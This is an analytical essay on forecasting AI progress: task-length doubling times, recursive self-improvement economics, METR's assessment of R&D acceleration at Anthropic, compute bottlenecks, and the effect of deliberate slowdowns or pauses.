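Naam's 16 minutes already includes an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and tool errors, and Naam reports that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change the conclusions much. That is reasonable for the task length itself, since the October figures in the table differ by less than a factor of three. It is harder to accept for the growth rate, because the same published numbers fit both a slowdown to a 19-month doubling time and a trend with a 6-month doubling time. The calculation is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks and extends the curve to much shorter ones. The 50 percent length is more reliable because it is closer to the measured groups, and its doubling time stays between 3.9 and 5.0 months in all three cases.

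June to October is also a very short period, with time for only one doubling even if the doubling time is four months. On October's curve, doubling the 80 percent length would raise the success rate on tasks of the old length from 80 percent to about 86 percent. With a 19-month doubling time, it would rise to about 82 percent. A small change in the mix of requests, or in how the classifier judges them, could hide or create a difference of that size.

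OpenAI compares whatever tasks its researchers delegated each month, not a fixed set, and the mix of tasks changed. According to Infobae, the company warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI's September report described notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, two kinds of work with very high success rates. If agents succeeded at 80 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of everything else, an increase in monitoring from 20 to 40 percent of tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36 to 47 percent without any improvement in the models.

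Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI's researchers now give agents higher-level and longer tasks than they did at the start of the year. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this change, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March. If researchers keep delegating harder work until the failures become annoying, the success rate could stay flat while the models improve quickly.

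Other commentators haven't settled the disagreement. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart as a reason to doubt extrapolations. Hanania also quotes a critic who points to rapid exponential growth on METR's tasks, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a research benchmark called RE-Bench. All three measure performance on benchmarks, so they can't show whether the growth extends to real work. METR's finding that capability at Anthropic is rising about twice as fast as before has the same limitation, because it also relies on a benchmark index.

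The evidence for a large gap today is fairly strong, since it comes from two companies' internal work and agrees with METR's study of code changes. The evidence on how the gap is changing is much weaker. It suggests the gap is constant or widening slowly, because the 50 percent length has grown almost as fast as the benchmarks predict, but seven months of data from one company can't rule out a real slowdown. Even slow widening would matter over decades, because a doubling time of five months instead of four makes growth about 4,000 times smaller after twenty years.

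### More code than finished software

The ability to do longer tasks is only an input to what a company produces, and use of AI has grown faster than the length of the tasks it can do. The typical OpenAI researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day in October, up from 0.5 in May, a doubling about every six weeks. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use cost $2,400, 62 percent more than in September. There is no comparable measure of OpenAI's research output, and TechRadar notes that increased research activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

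Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared activity with output among software developers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Activity therefore grew as much as 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold. If the two followed a power law, the exponent would be

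ln 1.3 / ln 2.8 ≈ 0.25

Activity would have to double four times for releases to double once. If activity doubled every six months, releases would double every two years. Over ten years, activity would grow about a million-fold and releases 32-fold.

These numbers can't establish such a law, because they describe one early change and 180 percent is the top of a range. Developers may also need time to turn extra code into products. But the direction makes sense, since someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users. OpenAI expects the same in research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and become the main bottlenecks.

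In a July 2026 METR note about Anthropic, Thomas Kwa also finds a large difference between activity and productivity, but he is more optimistic. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. If the increase were exactly twofold, productivity would have doubled once while merged code doubled three times. Merged code is a stricter measure than written code because someone has to accept the change, but it can still add little to the final product.

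## What happens if the doubling time itself changes

Real doubling times drift. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter went from doubling in under five months to doubling in about nine, while the length of tasks AI can complete began to double faster. When T varies over time, the number of doublings is

doublings = ∫ dt / T(t)

Each month contributes a fraction of a doubling, and the integral adds up these fractions. A month contributes a quarter of a doubling when the doubling time T is 4 months and a twelfth when T is 12 months. One year at each pace therefore gives 3 + 1 = 4 doublings, or 16-fold growth over the two years. Averaging the two doubling times to 8 months would wrongly give 3 doublings, or 8-fold growth.

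### Doublings that get shorter or longer

A simple way to let T drift is to make each doubling take r times as long as the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

The next table starts from a doubling time of 7 months.

| r | Thousand-fold | Million-fold | Billion-fold | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
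| 0.9 | 3.8 years | 5.1 years | 5.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.95 | 4.7 years | 7.5 years | 9.2 years | 11.7 years |
| 1 | 5.8 years | 11.7 years | 17.5 years | never |
| 1.05 | 7.3 years | 19 years | 39 years | never |
| 1.1 | 9.3 years | 33 years | 96 years | never |

A 10 percent change per doubling has a large effect because it compounds 29 times on the way to a billionfold increase. If each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last (r = 1.1), the thirtieth takes more than nine years. If each takes 10 percent less time (r = 0.9), the thirtieth takes ten days.

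If r is above 1, growth never stops, but it is no longer exponential. The growth factor becomes a power of time:

growth factor = (1 + (r − 1)t/T)^(ln 2 / ln r)

If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last (r = 1.1), the quantity eventually grows roughly as time to the power 7.3. After 17.5 years it has grown about 24,000-fold, compared with about a billion-fold if the doubling time had stayed fixed.

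If r is below 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, T/(1 − r). At r = 0.9 that is 70 months. No real process can follow the formula to the end, since the hundredth doubling would take nine minutes, and training a large model takes weeks or months. Eventually some step in the work can't go any faster, which sets a minimum doubling time. If that minimum is a month, growth follows the formula for 19 doublings and then continues at one doubling a month. Growth no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but a billion-fold increase still takes only 6 years, so rejecting the infinite result doesn't rule out the rapid growth before it.

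Estimating r from past data is hard. Task length doubled every 7.1 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and every 4.7 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the doubling time dropped once and now stays at 4.7 months, a billion-fold increase from February 2026 takes almost 12 years. But the same two averages also fit a steady decline in which each doubling takes about 6 percent less time than the last. In that case, a billion-fold increase takes less than four and a half years, and the formula gives an infinite task length in 2031. To choose between the two, a forecaster needs to explain why T changed.

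### AI that does AI research

The main reason to expect shorter doubling times is that AI has begun to do some of the work of improving AI. Models write training code, run experiments and help prepare data. If a better model speeds up this work, its successor arrives sooner and speeds the work up again.

People call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. In a July note, METR (2026) lists meanings ranging from any feedback at all to fully autonomous development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists led by METR's Tom Cunningham, therefore focuses more narrowly on whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

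Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a case in which AI systems take over all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. Forethought expects that a company could then run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would immediately become much faster. Better software would make the automated researchers more numerous or more capable, but further improvements would be harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Progress would keep accelerating only if the first effect outweighed the second.

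The model that Whitfill and colleagues used for computing slowdowns can express both forces, with total research effort R in place of computing for experiments:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

As before, λ is the benefit of extra effort and β the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency A roughly doubles the effort those chips can supply. R is then proportional to A, and

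growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if the return to research, λ/β, is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once.

This model also determines r. Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes

r = 2^(β − λ)

times as long as the one before. An r of 0.9 corresponds to λ − β = 0.15, and an r of 1.1 to λ − β = −0.14. Starting from a 7-month doubling time, two economists whose estimates of λ − β differ by only 0.3 could therefore disagree about whether a billion-fold gain takes 6 years or 96.

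When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months and concludes that it has probably grown faster than research effort, which would put the return above 1. The six-month figure is a compromise between eight months for training and about four for the cost of running models. Forethought acknowledges that the four-month figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, although both figures leave out some gains from post-training. Using eight months instead of six would lower the estimated return by a quarter.

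*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so the ratio of their growth rates is exactly 1. When research is fully automated, that ratio is the borderline between progress that accelerates and progress that fizzles out. Studies of other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, are less encouraging because they have found that steady progress takes ever more research effort.

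### How strong the feedback is now

People still direct AI research, so today's feedback is weaker than in Forethought's scenario. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* multiplies three factors to measure it:

P = (return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms)

If P is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The first factor is 1, as above. For the third factor, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. P therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5).

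If research productivity rises 15 percent with each point, it doubles every five points. The length of task that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability has also doubled with roughly every five-point rise. To sustain its own acceleration, AI would therefore have to double research productivity each time the length of task it can complete doubled.

The available evidence falls short of that. Anthropic's engineers estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the early-2025 model whose benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. The gain per point is then

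ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

and P is about 0.56. The economists consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. In the July note on merged code, Kwa (2026) put the gain in researchers' output at more than twofold, though others at METR disagree. A gain of exactly twofold would make P about 0.28. Either figure could overstate the feedback, because research also needs chips and data, and people's work is only part of the total.

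P is an average over more than a year, and it has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and the models' win rate rose from 50 percent for its 2025 models to 64 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

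Feedback can speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself. Suppose that, without AI's help, people and experiments would improve algorithms at a steady rate. An improvement of one unit then leads to P units of further improvement, which lead to P² more, and so on. If P is below 1, the total is

1 + P + P² + … = 1 / (1 − P)

Algorithms eventually improve 1.4 times as fast if P is 0.28, 2.3 times as fast if it is 0.56, and ten times as fast if it is 0.9. In all three cases, the doubling time T shortens and then settles at a new value. T keeps shrinking without growth in other inputs only if P reaches 1.

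*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It adds that an AI company could cross the threshold before any acceleration became visible. A fast pace alone therefore can't show whether a company has crossed it.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If Naam's measure of strength corresponds to P, then P is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback speeds up algorithmic progress by only 11 to 25 percent. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and says that better data could change this assessment.

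### The need for experiments

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when a project needs both inputs and high when one can replace the other. Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important, and AI then supplies a million times more thinking with no extra computing for experiments.

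| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 250,000-fold |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

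Forethought argues that better algorithms can ease the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works well if small experiments reveal what will help a large model, but badly if researchers have to test ideas near full scale. They may well have to, because the largest algorithmic gains of the past decade barely showed in small models. Training time poses a similar problem, and Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten it too.

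AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have a clear limit. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The economists therefore expect growth spurts, in which T shortens for a while and then lengthens again as the slow parts begin to limit progress. METR adds in its July note that none of the evidence for these bottlenecks is overwhelming, and that an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible.

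### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the feedback has begun to shorten T comes from one company. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined data on training, computing and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

METR found that Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the speed-up could be closer to 1.3-fold or 3-fold. If a 1.9-fold speed-up lasted and applied equally to a 7-month doubling time, the doubling time would fall to 3.7 months, and growth over ten years would rise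 from 145,000-fold to about 6 billion-fold.

If METR is right that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, better algorithms, data and training methods must have supplied all of the speed-up, which means that they sped up by more than 1.9 times. For example, suppose that effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year, fourfold from computing and threefold from algorithms. The index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so 1.9 times the pace requires growth of

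12^1.9 ≈ 112-fold a year

If computing still contributes a fourfold gain, algorithms have to contribute a 28-fold gain, so their doubling time would have fallen from 7.6 months to 2.5. Feedback alone could produce this threefold acceleration with a P of about 0.67, so even this result wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself. But it would be hard to reconcile with Naam's much weaker loop, unless most of the speed-up came from something other than AI.

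METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Part of the reasoning, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that any of them could have sustained it for so long. The figure is a subjective estimate, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had disagreements and doubts.

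Other evidence is weaker. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and individual speed doesn't translate directly into company-wide progress. Staff also told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely makes important contributions on its own.

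The acceleration is clearest in models that the public can't use. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Mowshowitz concedes that the results for public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate.

METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how this could happen if AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms while abilities that matter more to the wider economy improve slowly. METR adds that the comparison period may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25 percent higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up would be 1.5-fold rather than 1.9-fold.

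METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes the breakdown of progress into computing, data and algorithms, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the cuts because the details could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

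The size of AI's share has practical consequences. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it raises the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times the old one, somewhat short of that line. METR's Ajeya Cotra nonetheless thought the company had already crossed it, and Anthropic told investors that it might do so imminently, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports.

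### Growing inputs as a rival explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, instead attribute much of the speed-up to growth in spending and other inputs. Hyperdimensional mentions that some of METR's critics had similar doubts, pointing out that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its capabilities.

METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so spending on other parts of research could still be the cause. But in the steady-growth model, a lasting threefold acceleration in algorithms requires inputs to grow three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If they used to triple every year, they would now have to grow 27-fold a year. A sudden burst of spending could have the same effect for a while, because algorithmic progress speeds up when research effort jumps, then slows as the easier improvements run out.

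The two explanations also overlap. When a company spends ten times as much on coding agents, an economist can count the extra computing as an input, and METR can count the agents' work as AI doing research. The explanations differ in how much each dollar of agent time achieves. T can keep falling on a constant budget if agents get better at research with every model, but it will lengthen again once spending slows if the company is mostly buying more agents. The redacted breakdown of progress would probably help settle the matter, as would figures on how much AI companies spend on running models for research, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on that spending.

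### Ideas that get harder to find

Even with unlimited chips, the doubling time would lengthen if research effort stopped growing and AI didn't make up the difference. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but the workforce can't keep growing that fast. A company that started with 1,000 researchers and tripled that number every year would have 59 million after ten years.

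With research effort fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If efficiency is tripling every year at the start, the first doubling takes 7.6 months. If β is 1, the next two doublings take 15 and 30 months, and efficiency grows 17-fold in ten years. If β is 0.5, it grows about 57-fold over the same period. If it kept tripling every year, it would grow 59,000-fold.

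AI research agents could meet the same difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that people have often observed agents make quick gains when optimising an algorithm, then hit diminishing returns. But a more capable agent can find improvements its predecessor missed. Historical estimates of β are also based on research by humans, and nobody knows whether they apply to AI.

### Deliberate slowing

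Companies and governments can also lengthen T on purpose. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow improvements to their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

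The effect is so small because the delay holds up one large training run while other research continues. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods, and the run can then start with those methods and more chips. The main loss is six weeks of the new model's help with research. If the new model made research 5 to 7 percent faster than the current one does, that loss would be two to three days, which is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks.

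Stopping all capability research for six weeks would have a larger effect, but an early halt would still delay progress by less than six weeks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a company's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it does research, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power used. A six-week halt at the start postpones the end by about 15 days, because research resumes with 17 percent more computing power and is then faster at each stage than it would have been without the halt. A halt just before the end postpones it by about 39 days, since little time remains to catch up.

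A compulsory wait before each new model is allowed to help with research would have a more lasting effect, because it recurs with every generation. Suppose each generation brings one doubling, the doubling time starts at 7 months and shrinks by 10 percent each time, and every generation has to wait two months. A billion-fold increase then takes 10.6 years, compared with 5.6 without the wait, and T can never fall below two months. Gan finds that such a wait can backfire if only one country adopts it. It slows the leader late in the period, when a rival can catch up at a high level of capability, and so raises the risk of a catastrophe worldwide.

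A leader that stops alone keeps some of its advantage. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas and has fewer of them left to use as the gap closes. If both sides pause, both keep accumulating chips. After a two-year pause, a follower that secretly resumed research could close the same gap in 5.7 months, leaving the other side less than half as long to detect the breach and respond.
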